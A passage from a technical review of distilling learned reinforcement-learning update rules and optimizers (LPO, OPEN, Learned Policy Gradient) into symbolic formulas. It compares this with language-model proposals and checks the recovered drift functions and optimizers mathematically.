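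Lange and colleagues removed the parts one at a time. Fixing the learning rates did little harm, since they soon settled to constants anyway. Fixing the weights by a conventional rule hurt performance. The researchers therefore plotted the learned weights against each candidate's rank and fitted a curve by hand:

$$w_j = \mathrm{softmax}\left(20\left[1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left(\frac{\mathrm{rank}(j)}{N} - 0.5\right)\right)\right]\right), \qquad \beta \approx 12.5$$

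where $N$ is the population size, the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of 1. Under this formula, a candidate a quarter of the way down the ranking gets about 45% of the top candidate's weight, and the median candidate gets practically nothing. The formula performed about as well as the network on simulated robot tasks over five runs, and better after tuning $\beta$. It worked for much the same reasons as the formula for LPO. The part with a memory turned out to be dispensable, and the remaining part was close to a function of one variable.

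Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SYMBOL*, also work on optimization without gradients, but their system generates formulas directly instead of distilling them from a learned rule. At every step, an LSTM generates a new formula, symbol by symbol, and the optimizer uses it to move the population. In two of the three training methods, the reward depends on how closely this population follows that of a teacher, the human-designed optimizer MadDE. The third method uses no teacher.

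The version that combined imitation with a reward for progress scored 0.972 on unseen test problems from the training distribution, where 1 is best, compared with 0.940 for MadDE. Its formulas are short. In 50 runs on one test function, two of them accounted for 82% of all steps. One is

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.18(x^* - x) + 0.42(x_i^* - x)$$

where $x^*$ is the best solution that any candidate has found and $x_i^*$ the best that this candidate has found. It moves each candidate 60% of the way towards a point between the two. The other common formula replaces $x$ inside the brackets with a randomly chosen candidate, which spreads the population out. Each step is thus perfectly readable. The choice of when to explore and when to converge remains inside the LSTM, and that choice is a large part of what the system learned.

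*OptScientist* (Ma, Liang and Zhu, 2026) uses the train-then-fit technique to model observed outcomes as solutions to an optimization problem. A network learns the problem's objective and possibly its constraints, and symbolic regression then fits a formula to each of these components. The applications include people's choices between risky options and central banks' interest-rate decisions. The recovered objective isn't an update rule, because no learner trains on it. The similarly named *OPTScientist* (2026) is a separate system that searches directly for optimizer programs.

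Still, work on distilling optimizers could borrow two practices from Ma and colleagues. They tested their method on 99 problems with known answers, while Zheng and colleagues had a handful. The method recovered the exact order of outcomes on 88 of the problems in their discrete form and 78 in their continuous form. They also delete any term of the objective that doesn't depend on the outcome, because it can't affect which outcome is best. Lu and colleagues plotted the slope of LPO's objective instead of its value for the same reason.

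Other researchers don't use a separate teacher. *Generalizable Symbolic Optimizer Learning* (Song, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model built from symbols that converts directly into a formula, so there is no fitting step that could lose fidelity. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) learns the coefficients of a polynomial rule. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (Finkelstein and Brum, 2026) searches over expressions for the update itself.

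The most direct successor to Zheng and colleagues' pipeline is in reinforcement learning, where Goldie and colleagues adapted it to several kinds of learned rule. They chose the most accurate formula regardless of length, rather than using PySR's usual selection criterion, because this consistently produced better agents.

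## A controlled comparison of ways to distil learned rules

The main controlled evidence on distillation in reinforcement learning comes from a 2025 study by Goldie and colleagues. It applied the same treatments to several learned rules that differ in how many inputs they take and whether they have a memory. Automatic formula fitting worked for the rule with two underlying variables, did badly with eight inputs and failed with twenty.

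### The teachers

| Teacher | What it replaces | Inputs | Memory | Meta-trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | PPO's drift function | Transformations of $r$ and $A$ | No | Ant, or four MinAtar games |
| No Features | The optimizer | 8 | No | Ant, or four MinAtar games |
| Feed-forward OPEN | The optimizer | 20 | No | Ant, or four MinAtar games |
| Recurrent OPEN | The optimizer | 20 per step | Yes | Four MinAtar games |
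| Learned Policy Gradient | The policy and value updates | 19 per step | Yes | Random gridworlds |

No Features is a plain learned optimizer. Its eight inputs are the current value of a parameter, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. Learned Policy Gradient is a much larger network, with about 200,000 weights, that processes 20 steps of experience at a time. OPEN has only about 1,000 weights, but it is the hardest teacher to express as a formula because it has so many inputs.

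*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* describes how OPEN addresses three difficulties of reinforcement learning. The data keep changing as the agent improves, so OPEN receives the fraction of training completed and the fraction of passes completed over the current batch. Networks can also lose their ability to learn new things, partly because some neurons stop responding. OPEN therefore receives the depth of each parameter's layer and the dormancy of neurons, which is a neuron's average activation divided by the average for its layer. Dormancy is near 1 for a typical neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Finally, the agent has to explore, so OPEN can add random noise to the parameters.

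For each parameter, the network produces three outputs $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$, which determine the update

$$\hat u = \alpha_1 o_1 e^{\alpha_2 o_2} + \alpha_3 o_3\,\epsilon$$

where the $\alpha$ are small constants and $\epsilon$ is a fresh random number. The exponential lets a small network produce steps of very different sizes. The noise term applies only to the policy, and because $o_3$ depends on the inputs, OPEN can learn when and where to add noise. In the last stage, the optimizer subtracts the average update over all parameters, which keeps the parameters from growing until the computation breaks down.

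The original OPEN is recurrent. For the feed-forward version, Goldie and colleagues removed the memory and relied on the six running averages instead, so they didn't have to replace a hidden state with a window of past gradients, as Zheng and colleagues had to. But the formula search has 20 variables, because OPEN receives the gradient and each running average as two numbers, a logarithm and a sign.

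### The treatments and the tests

The researchers first meta-trained each network in the usual way, except for recurrent OPEN, where they used an existing one. They call this black-box learning. They then tried up to four alternatives:

- Same-size distillation trains a second network with the same architecture to imitate the teacher.
- Smaller distillation does the same with every layer half as wide.
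- Symbolic distillation fits a formula to the teacher with PySR.
- Language-model proposal doesn't use the teacher at all. OpenAI's o3-mini receives a hand-designed rule and its score, writes a new rule as code, sees how well that one scores, and tries again.

The test tasks were the four MinAtar games, four simulated robots from Brax (Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and Walker), the pole-balancing task Cartpole, and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. For a rule meta-trained on Ant, the other nine tasks count as out-of-distribution, although three of them are also Brax robots. Learned Policy Gradient was tested only on MinAtar.

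The researchers used each rule to train 16 agents per task, each from a different random seed. They divided each score by the teacher's average on that task and reported the mean of the middle half of the scores, with 95% confidence intervals. A score of 1 means that a student matches its teacher, which may itself perform poorly.

They meta-trained each rule only once because meta-training takes a lot of compute. The intervals therefore show how much agents vary under one fixed rule, but don't include the variation that would come from training another teacher or repeating the formula search. This matters especially for symbolic distillation, because two searches on the same data can return different formulas.

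### How the students imitate their teachers

To distil a rule, Goldie and colleagues generate artificial inputs, record the teacher's outputs and adjust the student to minimize the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. They prefer artificial inputs to recordings from real training runs because recordings can be heavily skewed towards a few common situations. But a student trained on artificial inputs may use much of its limited capacity to fit combinations that never occur in real training.

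To find formulas, the researchers generate one large fixed batch of data and test every candidate on it. The search for an LPO formula allows up to 40 nodes and uses 31 populations of candidates, while the search for optimizer formulas allows up to 60 nodes and uses 160 populations. For LPO, they also require formulas to use $r-1$ and $\log r$ rather than $r$ itself, which steers the search towards valid drift functions.

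Goldie and colleagues then take the closest fit. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026) instead used the default rule in PySR's underlying engine, which discards every formula whose error exceeds 1.5 times the lowest error, then picks the one with the best trade-off between accuracy and length from the rest. For the toy optimizer described earlier, the five-node formula had an error of 0.00006 and the seven-node formula had an error of 0.00001. The trade-off alone selects the five-node formula, but the threshold would exclude it. So even the default gives up little accuracy, and Goldie and colleagues don't report how much taking the closest fit improved agent training.

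They also give no figures for fidelity, and treat good performance on the meta-training tasks as the sign that distillation worked. So when a formula trains agents badly, we can't tell from the results alone whether it fitted the teacher poorly or fitted it well but failed because of small errors in important places.

### Does distillation need extra samples?

Goldie and colleagues list all three kinds of distillation as requiring "No Extra" samples, because the artificial inputs require no interaction with a task. But while a student network learns to imitate its teacher, they periodically use it to train agents on the meta-training tasks, and they keep the version that does best. They also run such tests during symbolic distillation, on the best-fitting formula after each of the search's 40 rounds.

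One training run on Ant takes 30 million simulated steps, so these 40 tests take at least 1.2 billion. That is small compared with the number needed to train the teacher. Evolution strategies with the study's population of 64 need 1.92 billion steps for a single generation on Ant, and the original LPO took 672 generations, though with half the population. For someone who already has a teacher, "almost no extra" would be a fair description of the samples these tests use.

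Goldie and colleagues rate language-model proposal as needing few samples because such systems typically evaluate tens of candidate rules. Distilling a rule into a formula takes a similar number of tests, forty, but it also requires a teacher, so language-model proposal needs fewer samples overall.

Using the tests to choose the version of a student network that trains the best agents adds a small round of meta-learning to the imitation. It also favours versions that scored well by chance. If a student slightly outperforms its teacher on the meta-training tasks, this selection may be the reason.

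### Results for each teacher

| Teacher | Same-size network | Smaller network | Formula | Language-model proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Similar to teacher, sometimes better on new tasks | Similar to teacher | Similar to teacher | Worst on meta-training tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | Fails where the teacher fails | Can be worse than teacher | Struggles; invalid numbers on new tasks after MinAtar | Best on both |
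| Feed-forward OPEN | Slightly better on new tasks after MinAtar | Can be worse than teacher | Fails; invalid numbers on new tasks after MinAtar | Fails |
| Learned Policy Gradient | Higher average on new tasks, but overlapping intervals | Higher average on new tasks | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Recurrent OPEN | Poor | Not reported | Not attempted | Better than teacher on new tasks |

LPO is the success story for formulas. All three kinds of student trained agents about as well as the teacher did, and they often did slightly better on new tasks. This supports the result of Lu and colleagues with newly trained teachers, a wider set of tasks and no human deciding which features to keep. The automatic formulas are harder to read than the hand-fitted one, though. Goldie and colleagues rate the interpretability of symbolic distillation as medium because it tends to introduce many constants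 that obscure what a formula does. (The ratings are their own subjective judgement.)

No Features did poorly partly because of its teacher. The version meta-trained on Ant failed to learn a useful rule, so its students failed too. The version meta-trained on MinAtar is a better test of distillation. Its formula produced invalid numbers on new tasks, the kind that result from dividing zero by zero or from parameters that grow without limit. The researchers left this formula and the OPEN formula from MinAtar out of their plots, so the plots omit two of the worst outcomes.

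With OPEN's 20 inputs, the search converged on simple formulas that were almost constant. Such a formula can't train an agent because it pushes all parameters in the same direction regardless of their gradients. If the optimizer then subtracts the average update, almost nothing is left.

### Why more inputs defeat the search

Each additional input is another candidate for every leaf of the expression tree. A tree with ten leaves can be filled in about 59,000 ways with three inputs, a billion with eight and 10 trillion with twenty, not counting the choice of operators.

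The cap on length also matters. A weighted sum of $n$ inputs needs $n$ variables, $n$ constants, $n$ multiplications and $n-1$ additions, or $4n-1$ nodes. For No Features this comes to 31, about half the limit. For OPEN it comes to 79, so a limit of 60 rules out even a plain weighted sum of all the inputs. The teacher may not need all of them, but the search has to identify which ones the formula can omit. Splitting gradients into logarithms and signs makes formulas longer still. Plain gradient descent, $-0.1g$, takes three nodes if $g$ is an input. If the inputs are $\log|g|$ and the sign of $g$, it takes six, because the formula has to multiply the sign by an exponential to recover $g$.

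Squared error may also have misdirected the search. The random number $\epsilon$ was one of the 20 inputs, and the formula recovered for Ant uses only $\epsilon$ and one other. Suppose a teacher's output is $-g + 3\epsilon$, where $g$ and $\epsilon$ both have variance 1. The noise accounts for 9 of the 10 units of variance, so the formula $3\epsilon$ has an $R^2$ of 0.9 even though it ignores the gradient. Goldie and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Fitting separate formulas to the three outputs $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ could test it, because the noise would no longer hide the part of the update that does the learning.

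The results therefore don't establish a limit at a particular number of inputs. The optimizers also differ from LPO in other ways, and a longer search or a better encoding might have succeeded. Zheng and colleagues obtained usable formulas with 60 variables, although the variables were past values of only three Adam-style inputs.

### Rules with a memory

Goldie and colleagues did not attempt symbolic distillation of the two recurrent teachers. Using the 20-step window of Zheng and colleagues would turn the 19 inputs of Learned Policy Gradient into $19 \times 20 = 380$ variables, and OPEN would need 400. There are about $6 \times 10^{25}$ ways to fill the ten leaves of an expression tree from 380 variables, and a weighted sum of all 380 would have 1,519 nodes.

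The obstacle differs between the two teachers. Learned Policy Gradient only processes 20 steps at a time, so a 20-step window would contain all of its input. OPEN carries its memory through an entire training run, which for MinAtar with the study's settings is roughly 39,000 updates (about 1,220 batches with 32 updates each). A 20-step window would cover 0.05% of that run and omit any information OPEN had stored earlier.

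Long memories were also a problem for distillation into a network. The researchers trained one student of recurrent OPEN on sequences of 20 steps and another on sequences of 100, and neither did well. Even 100 steps is only about 0.25% of a run. A student could match its teacher over those steps and then drift, because each error in its memory affects every later step. Distilling Learned Policy Gradient, whose sequences are short, raised the average score on new tasks.

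One of the researchers' proposals for future work is to compress the inputs with a network, then search for a formula that uses the compressed inputs. This would make the search easier, but a person could then read only the formula, not the network's part of the rule. Compression can also have drawbacks, as Tan and colleagues found with language models.

### Why copying a network can improve it

A network can gain from imitating another network of the same size. The usual explanation is that distillation acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details. A teacher that has adapted too closely to its meta-training tasks may have a rule with a sensible overall shape plus some irregularities that help only on those tasks. A student trained to minimise squared error tends to learn the overall shape first, because that reduces the error most. If the researchers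 stop training early enough, the student won't learn some of the irregularities.

The spikes in LPO's map may be an example. The hand-fitted formula performed no worse without them, and the same would probably be true of a student network that smoothed them out.

Half-width networks did worse than same-size ones for some optimizers, although they should regularise even more strongly. Goldie and colleagues suggest that a small student can't represent everything useful in the teacher. OPEN is already tiny, but Learned Policy Gradient has more weights than it needs and did benefit from a smaller student.

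The gains are modest, and the study can't separate the effect of regularisation from that of choosing students by their scores. Choosing students only by how closely they match their teachers would be a useful control. Goldie and colleagues still recommend same-size distillation for every feed-forward rule and for recurrent rules with short sequences, since it is quick and occasionally helps. It doesn't make the rule easier to understand, because the result is another black box.

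### Why language-model proposals do well on new tasks

The proposals start from a rule that already works: PPO's drift function for LPO, plain gradient descent for the feed-forward optimizers, and Adam for recurrent OPEN. The best proposals often stay close to it. Goldie and colleagues describe the best alternative to recurrent OPEN as very similar to Adam and say the language model found it early. Later attempts to use more of OPEN's inputs performed much worse.

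The productive part of a search can be short, as in a conversation that the researchers include for LPO. PPO scored 0.970. The model's first suggestion caused an error, and the corrected version scored 0.975. The next two suggestions scored 0.941 and 0.630. The corrected version is identical to the function that the researchers list as the best proposal for Ant, so the search seems to have gained about half a percent over PPO and then stopped improving.

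A rule that changes so little has few opportunities to overfit. People had already tested PPO and Adam on a wide range of tasks, and the proposals benefit from that testing. Goldie and colleagues don't discuss how unmodified PPO, gradient descent or Adam would perform on the same new tasks, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed.

The proposed optimizers also had the advantage of a learning rate that the researchers tuned separately for every task, including the supposedly unseen ones. The tuned rates range from 0.0003 on Ant to 0.007 on Breakout for Adam, and from 0.00025 on Cartpole to 1.17 on Space Invaders for gradient descent, a factor of nearly 5,000. A neural optimizer and a formula fitted to it both have to determine the right step size from their inputs. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the learning rate amounts to giving the proposals a few trials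 on the test tasks. This tuning can't explain the LPO results in the same way, because a drift function has no learning rate of its own and all the LPO variants use a conventional tuned optimizer.

The proposals for feed-forward OPEN failed badly. Many caused errors, even though the model received a description of every input. The prompt may have contributed, because its example of a good idea is to divide the gradient by dormancy, which is zero for an inactive neuron. The best proposal for Ant divides by dormancy (plus 0.0000001) and scales each update by one minus the layer's relative depth, so the last layer never learns. These look like mistakes that a more capable model could avoid, and much stronger models have appeared since OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025.

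Goldie and colleagues conclude that, where a good starting rule exists, asking a language model for proposals is almost always better than symbolic distillation. Their results mostly support this if the goal is an algorithm that works on new tasks. On LPO's own meta-training tasks, however, the distilled formulas did clearly better than the proposals. Proposals also provide no information about what a teacher has learned, because the language model has no access to the teacher. The researchers noticed that the slopes of the proposed drift functions often resemble LPO's, but some resemblance is expected because both searches started from PPO.

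### Do formulas generalise better than networks?

Goldie and colleagues conclude that distilling a network into a formula is unlikely to improve performance. The researchers who discovered the optimizer Lion through an automatic search over formulas had suggested that formulas should transfer to new tasks better than networks do, which is plausible because a short formula has little room for task-specific details.

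The comparison provides strong evidence against the claim that rewriting a network as a formula makes it transfer better. Only the LPO formulas reliably matched their teachers, and the distilled networks showed similar gains on new tasks, so the gains probably have little to do with using a formula.

The evidence against the idea that short formulas generalise well is weaker. The researchers always chose the closest-fitting formula over simpler ones, which gives up much of the simplicity that is supposed to help. They report that closer fits trained better agents, but not whether this was true on new tasks in particular. The rules that transferred best for LPO, No Features and recurrent OPEN were also formulas. The language model proposed them as short programs derived from rules that people had designed and tested. Perhaps they transferred well because of that origin, and writing a rule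 in symbols has little effect by itself.

### Follow-up work in 2026

The distillation experiments seem to have no published replication, but several 2026 papers are relevant to the conclusions about language models. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator of tasks in which a language-model agent must write parts of a learning algorithm. The agent can test its code on some datasets, and the final evaluation uses others it has never seen.

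One experiment compared agents that started from a working implementation with agents that received only an empty template. On a selection of fast tasks, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced valid code in 92.4% of attempts with a working implementation and 75.4% without one. Its Elo rating, calculated from head-to-head comparisons, was 1101 with one and 899 without. The algorithms that started from a working implementation often stayed close to it, much like the 2025 proposals.

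The standard hand-designed algorithms had higher ratings than all three open-weight models in the main experiments, where the models started from empty templates. The algorithms' rating rose from 1129 on the known datasets to 1144 on the unseen ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 1031 to 998. The researchers see signs of overfitting in this pattern. The shifts are small, and one of the other models improved on unseen data, but the pattern fits the view that the 2025 proposals transferred well because of their starting points.

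Other work suggests that a conventional starting point isn't always necessary. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports competitive update rules from a search that did not require the usual division into a policy and a value estimate. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) does start from standard algorithms, PPO and two others, and reports some transfer between tasks.

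OPEN is still used as a network. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes using OPEN to train groups of agents to coordinate, a setting outside its original meta-training. On a flocking task, the final score was 0.79 when the agents' partners responded to them and 0.62 when the experimenters removed that feedback. A hand-designed rule did not benefit from the feedback. Without a formula for OPEN, the researchers could establish this sensitivity only by running the optimizer under both conditions.

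## Checking recovered formulas mathematically

Once an update rule is written as a formula, a reader can work out some of its properties with algebra, without any training runs. For example, they can check whether a drift function meets the conditions for convergence, find the ratio at which it starts to push an action's probability back, or see whether an optimizer's step depends on the gradient at all. These checks reveal problems in several published formulas, including some that trained agents well.

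### A proof for the hand-fitted drift

The drift function of Discovered Policy Optimisation treats positive and negative advantages separately, but both cases have the form

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(g(x)), \qquad g(x) = x - c\tanh(x/c)$$

For $A \ge 0$, $x = (r-1)A$ and $c = 2$. For $A < 0$, $x = A\log r$ and $c = 0.6$. Lu and colleagues verify the conditions by differentiating each case, but the shared form allows a single argument:

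1. The drift is never negative, because a ReLU never returns a negative number.
2. At $r = 1$, both $r-1$ and $\log r$ are zero. Hence $x = 0$, and $g(0) = 0$.
3. For small $x$, $\tanh(x/c)$ is close to $x/c - x^3/(3c^3)$, which makes $g(x)$ close to $x^3/(3c^2)$. The ReLU keeps this curve for positive $x$ and replaces it with zero for negative $x$. A cubic is flat at the origin, so the two pieces join without a corner and the slope there is zero. The slope with respect to $r$ is this slope times $A$ or $A/r$, so it is zero too.

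This covers a single action, whereas the theorem is about whole policies. In a given state, the drift of a policy $\pi$ from the old policy $\pi_k$ is the average

$$\mathfrak{D}(\pi|s) = \sum_a \pi_k(a|s)\, f(r_a, A_a), \qquad r_a = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}$$

Its derivative with respect to $\pi(a|s)$ is the slope of $f$, because the factors $\pi_k(a|s)$ and $1/\pi_k(a|s)$ cancel. When the policies agree, every ratio is 1 and all these derivatives are zero.

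Kuba and colleagues also require the drift to be continuous. The formula switches cases at $A = 0$, where both cases are zero, so it doesn't jump. For negative advantages, the penalty becomes infinite as $r$ approaches zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, does too, and Kuba and colleagues accept it as a drift.

### What the guarantee leaves out

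The theorem guarantees that each update raises the expected return by at least a weighted average of the drift between the old and new policies. Kuba and colleagues checked it on three tiny problems: a single choice among five actions, a row of five states, and a 5 × 5 grid. They tried four drift functions, including one that was zero everywhere. With each function, the return rose steadily to the optimum, and the learning curves were similar. Meeting the theorem's conditions is therefore a weak test of a formula, and it can't explain why one valid drift trains a simulated robot better than another.

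The theorem assumes exact updates, but real training only approximates them, so a single update can lower the return. Suppose an action is slightly better than average, but the critic estimates its advantage as −1. The formula then lowers the action's probability, possibly to 56% of its old value, and the return falls. The proof does not rule this out, and *DPO Rebuttal* describes a poor result in MuJoCo despite the proof.

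Noise can also change where an update stops. Liu (2026) points out, in notes on PPO's clipping, that the estimated advantage of one action in one state may be positive in some samples and negative in others, which discourages large ratios. For example, suppose that three out of four estimates are 1 and the fourth is −1. Under PPO, the positive samples stop pushing at $r = 1.2$ while the negative sample keeps pushing down, so the probability settles at 1.2 times its old value. Under Discovered Policy Optimisation, the average slope for $r > 1$ is

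$$0.75\left[1 - \tanh^2\left(\frac{r-1}{2}\right)\right] - 0.25$$

This is zero at about $r = 3.3$. If every estimate were positive, the slope would never reach zero. So the slope at a single advantage is not enough to predict where an action's probability ends up.

### Reading the printed drift functions

Goldie and colleagues print the formulas their searches found and the language model's best proposals. The results below are new calculations from those formulas and do not come from the paper. The researchers rounded the constants in the distilled formulas to two significant figures, which could shift the ratios calculated from them by about 0.02.

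The table shows the ratio at which the update reverses and starts to lower the probability of a good action or raise the probability of a bad one. PPO and the proposals use $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Drift function | Meets the three conditions? | Reversal for $A = 1$ | Reversal for $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | None; push stops at 1.20 | None; push stops at 0.80 |
| Hand-fitted formula | Yes | None | 0.56 |
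| Distilled from LPO (Ant) | Yes | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Distilled from LPO (MinAtar) | Only with a shifted ReLU | None | 0.63 |
| Language-model proposal (Ant) | Yes | None | 0.61 |
| Language-model proposal (MinAtar) | Yes | 1.19 | None; no penalty |

#### The formula from Ant

After simplification, the formula distilled from the Ant version of LPO is

$$f(r,A) = \frac{\tanh\left(\tanh^2(\log r)\right) + 0.98(\log r)^2}{D}$$

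$$D = \max\left(\tanh(0.19|A|),\ \frac{\max(0.50 - A,\ 1 - r,\ 0.53)}{1.28}\right)$$

The printed version is harder to read because, for instance, it has $(-0.80)^2$ divided by 0.50 in place of the constant 1.28, and two unnecessary absolute values. Both terms in the numerator are squares or functions of squares, so they can't be negative. They are zero at $r = 1$, and near that point their sum is about $2(\log r)^2$, which has zero slope at $r = 1$. The denominator is at least $0.53/1.28 = 0.41$, so the formula never divides by zero. All three conditions hold, even without an outer ReLU.

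The formula is thus roughly a quadratic penalty on $\log r$ whose strength depends on the advantage. $D$ stays at 0.41 for advantages between about 0 and 2.3. At $A = -1$ it is 1.17, so the penalty there is almost three times weaker than at $A = 1$.

For an action with advantage 1, the formula is stricter than PPO, because the action's probability can rise by only 13% before the update starts to lower it again. The limit is 35% at an advantage of 2, and above about 2.4 the update never reverses. Lu and colleagues described the opposite in LPO, whose updates weaken gradually for good actions and are most conservative for the largest advantages.

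The two formulas also disagree about bad actions. Both have rollback, but it begins at very different ratios:

| Advantage | Hand-fitted formula | Distilled from LPO (Ant) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| −2 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| −3 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

In the distilled formula, the worse an action looks, the more probability it can lose in one update, which is the opposite of the pattern in the hand-fitted formula. Someone who had only one of these formulas might easily present its pattern as something discovered about bad actions through meta-learning. But Goldie and colleagues trained a new LPO network, so the disagreement could come from different teacher networks, from errors in either fit, or from both, and we can't tell which from the formulas alone.

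#### The formula from MinAtar

The main part of the formula distilled from the MinAtar version is

$$f(r,A) = T^2 + \tanh\left(\frac{(r-1)A}{\max(1.74,\ A - \log r)}\right)$$

where $T$ is proportional to $r-1$ near $r = 1$. The formula also replaces any value below −0.86 with −0.86. At $r = 1$ it is zero, as required, but its slope there is $A/1.74$ for advantages up to 1.74, and 1 for larger ones. The value is negative when the policy has moved slightly against the advantage. At $r = 0.9$ and $A = 1$, for example, it is about −0.055. As printed, the formula fails two of the three conditions.

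The failure might matter less than it sounds. If every advantage is below 1.74, the unwanted slope reduces each action's initial push from $A$ to about $0.43A$. Scaling every push by the same factor doesn't change the direction of the update, and an optimizer such as Adam largely cancels the scaling.

With larger advantages, the scaling is uneven and can make the policy worse. Suppose a small update takes probability from an action with advantage 1.7 and divides it equally between actions with advantages 3 and 0. The receiving actions have an average advantage of 1.5, so the policy gets worse by 0.2 for each unit of probability moved. But the initial pushes are 0.72 for the action losing probability and 2 and 0 for the actions gaining it, which average 1, so the objective rises by 0.28 per unit.

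An outer ReLU in the surrounding program would remove the negative values. The LPO network has such a ReLU, and the floor at −0.86 suggests that the search was fitting values from before the ReLU is applied, since data that are never negative don't need a floor below zero. The printed listing doesn't show whether the program also applies a ReLU to the formula.

Even then, an ordinary ReLU would not be enough, because it would leave a corner at $r = 1$, with a slope of zero on one side and $A/1.74$ on the other. The proof of convergence would no longer apply. The return still could not fall under exact updates, because that part of the theorem needs only the first two conditions. Lu and colleagues used a shifted ReLU, which subtracts one millionth from its input first. This would remove the corner at $r = 1$ by making the drift exactly zero for ratios within about two millionths of 1 (when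 $A = 1$). The convergence proof depends on this interval, though it is too small to noticeably change how any agent trains.

Requiring the search to use $r-1$ and $\log r$ was therefore not enough to guarantee a valid drift function. A stricter template would be

$$f(r,A) = (\log r)^2\,h(r,A)^2$$

where $h$ can be any smooth function. Every formula of this form is non-negative, and it and its slope are zero at $r = 1$, so the search could not return an invalid one.

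Despite its defects, the MinAtar formula has both features that Lu and colleagues identified. At $A = -1$, rollback begins at $r = 0.63$. At $A = 1$, the push falls gradually from 0.43 just above $r = 1$ to 0.12 at $r = 2$. For advantages near 1.5, however, it dips slightly below zero just before $r = 2$. The Ant formula meets every condition of the theorem but lacks the gradual decline for good actions.

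#### The language model's proposals

The best proposal for Ant applies the penalty $|A|(|\log r| - 0.2)^2$ only to changes beyond a threshold, and only in the direction the advantage favours. For good actions, the push weakens but never drops below 40% of full strength. For bad actions, rollback begins when $r$ falls to 0.61, however large the advantage is. Both effects may simply result from replacing PPO's hard threshold with a smooth penalty that keeps growing.

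The best proposal for MinAtar is

$$f(r,A) = \max\left(0,\ A\left[\frac{x^2}{2} - \log\left(1 + \frac{x^2}{2}\right)\right]\right), \qquad x = \frac{\log r}{\epsilon}$$

The bracket is never negative, so when $A$ is negative, the product is zero or less, and taking the maximum with zero gives zero. The formula therefore applies no penalty to actions with negative advantage. PPO stops lowering such an action's probability once it reaches 0.8 of its old value, but this formula keeps lowering it at full strength until the update ends.

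A comment in the language model's generated code describes the last line as a way to "enforce non-negativity", so the effect may be unintended. The formula still meets all three conditions because they allow a penalty of zero. Replacing $A$ with $|A|$ outside the bracket would restore the missing half of the penalty.

### Reading the printed optimizers

For an optimizer, an obvious thing to check is whether reversing the gradient reverses the step. None of the four distilled optimizers passes. The formula from the feed-forward OPEN optimizer on Ant simplifies to

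$$\Delta = -0.00041 - 0.00014\,k\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a random number and $k$ lies between 0.76 and 1. A long-running average of the gradient affects $k$, but $k$ stays above 0.99 unless the size of that average is between roughly 0.4 and 2.6. The current gradient doesn't appear at all. With the study's settings, training on Ant takes 187,500 updates. If a program applied the formula as printed, the constant would move every parameter by about 77 in the same direction, while the noise would typically contribute about 0.06.

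The formula from OPEN on MinAtar contains more information:

$$\Delta = 0.00063\,|g|^{0.15}\,|m|^{0.12}\,e^{0.15\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\,e^{0.09p} - \tanh(0.0002\,\epsilon)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, $m$ is a running average of $g$, and $p$ is the parameter's current value. Apart from the noise, the result is always positive. The sign of $m$ affects only the size of the step, which is 36% larger when $m$ is positive than when it is negative.

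That dependence could matter, because OPEN subtracts the average update over all parameters. If the program does this to the formula's output too, updates for parameters with positive $m$ would tend to fall on one side of zero and updates for those with negative $m$ on the other. The formula would then contain a weak signal about the update direction, whereas only noise would remain in the Ant formula.

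The same subtraction would transform the No Features formula from MinAtar. As printed, it is almost exactly

$$\Delta = 0.00037\left(4.07 + m_{0.5} + m_{0.9} + m_{0.99} + m_{0.999} + 0.54g\right)$$

with negative results replaced by zero. If gradients are around 0.01, the constant 4.07 is about 90 times as large as all the other terms together. With the constant, the formula pushes every parameter in the same direction. Without it, the formula is ordinary momentum with several timescales.

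Subtracting the average could also explain the constants. If a later step removes any offset, nothing in meta-training keeps the teacher's offset small. But the search minimises the squared error of the raw output, so it has to reproduce the offset before anything else. Subtracting the average from the teacher's outputs before fitting would keep the search from fitting a number that has no effect.

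The remaining formula, from No Features on Ant, also always produces positive steps, though they grow with the gradient. It includes the expression $\sin(\cos(\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.06)))$, which is a constant, about 0.84. That teacher had failed to learn a useful rule, so the formula's defects may accurately reproduce the teacher's.

### Why a close fit can behave differently

Goldie and colleagues fit formulas to the teacher's output, which for LPO is the value of the drift function, but the learner uses only the function's slope. A formula can match the value closely and still have the wrong slope. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100(r-1))$ to a drift function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. At $r = 1$, this change in slope would cancel the push on an action with advantage 1.

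The published formulas give a less artificial example. At $r = 1.2$ and $A = 1$, the hand-fitted drift is 0.0007 and the one distilled from Ant is 0.157. The objective subtracts the drift from $rA = 1.2$, so the difference between the two drifts is comparatively small. But the slope of the objective is 0.99 with the hand-fitted formula and −0.42 with the distilled one, so the hand-fitted rule raises the action's probability and the distilled rule lowers it. Fitting the teacher's slope directly would penalise errors of this kind.

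An optimizer's output is the step itself, so a good fit to the output is closer to what matters. Even so, the squared error may barely change if the formula loses its dependence on the gradient. Testing the sign of the step at a few hundred inputs would reveal this and takes less than a second.

### Different formulas that train equally well

The same update rule can also have more than one correct formula. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove that a KL penalty can exactly reproduce the gradient of PPO's clipped objective. The penalty's coefficient varies by sample and is an explicit step function of the ratio and the advantage, with a jump at the clipping threshold.

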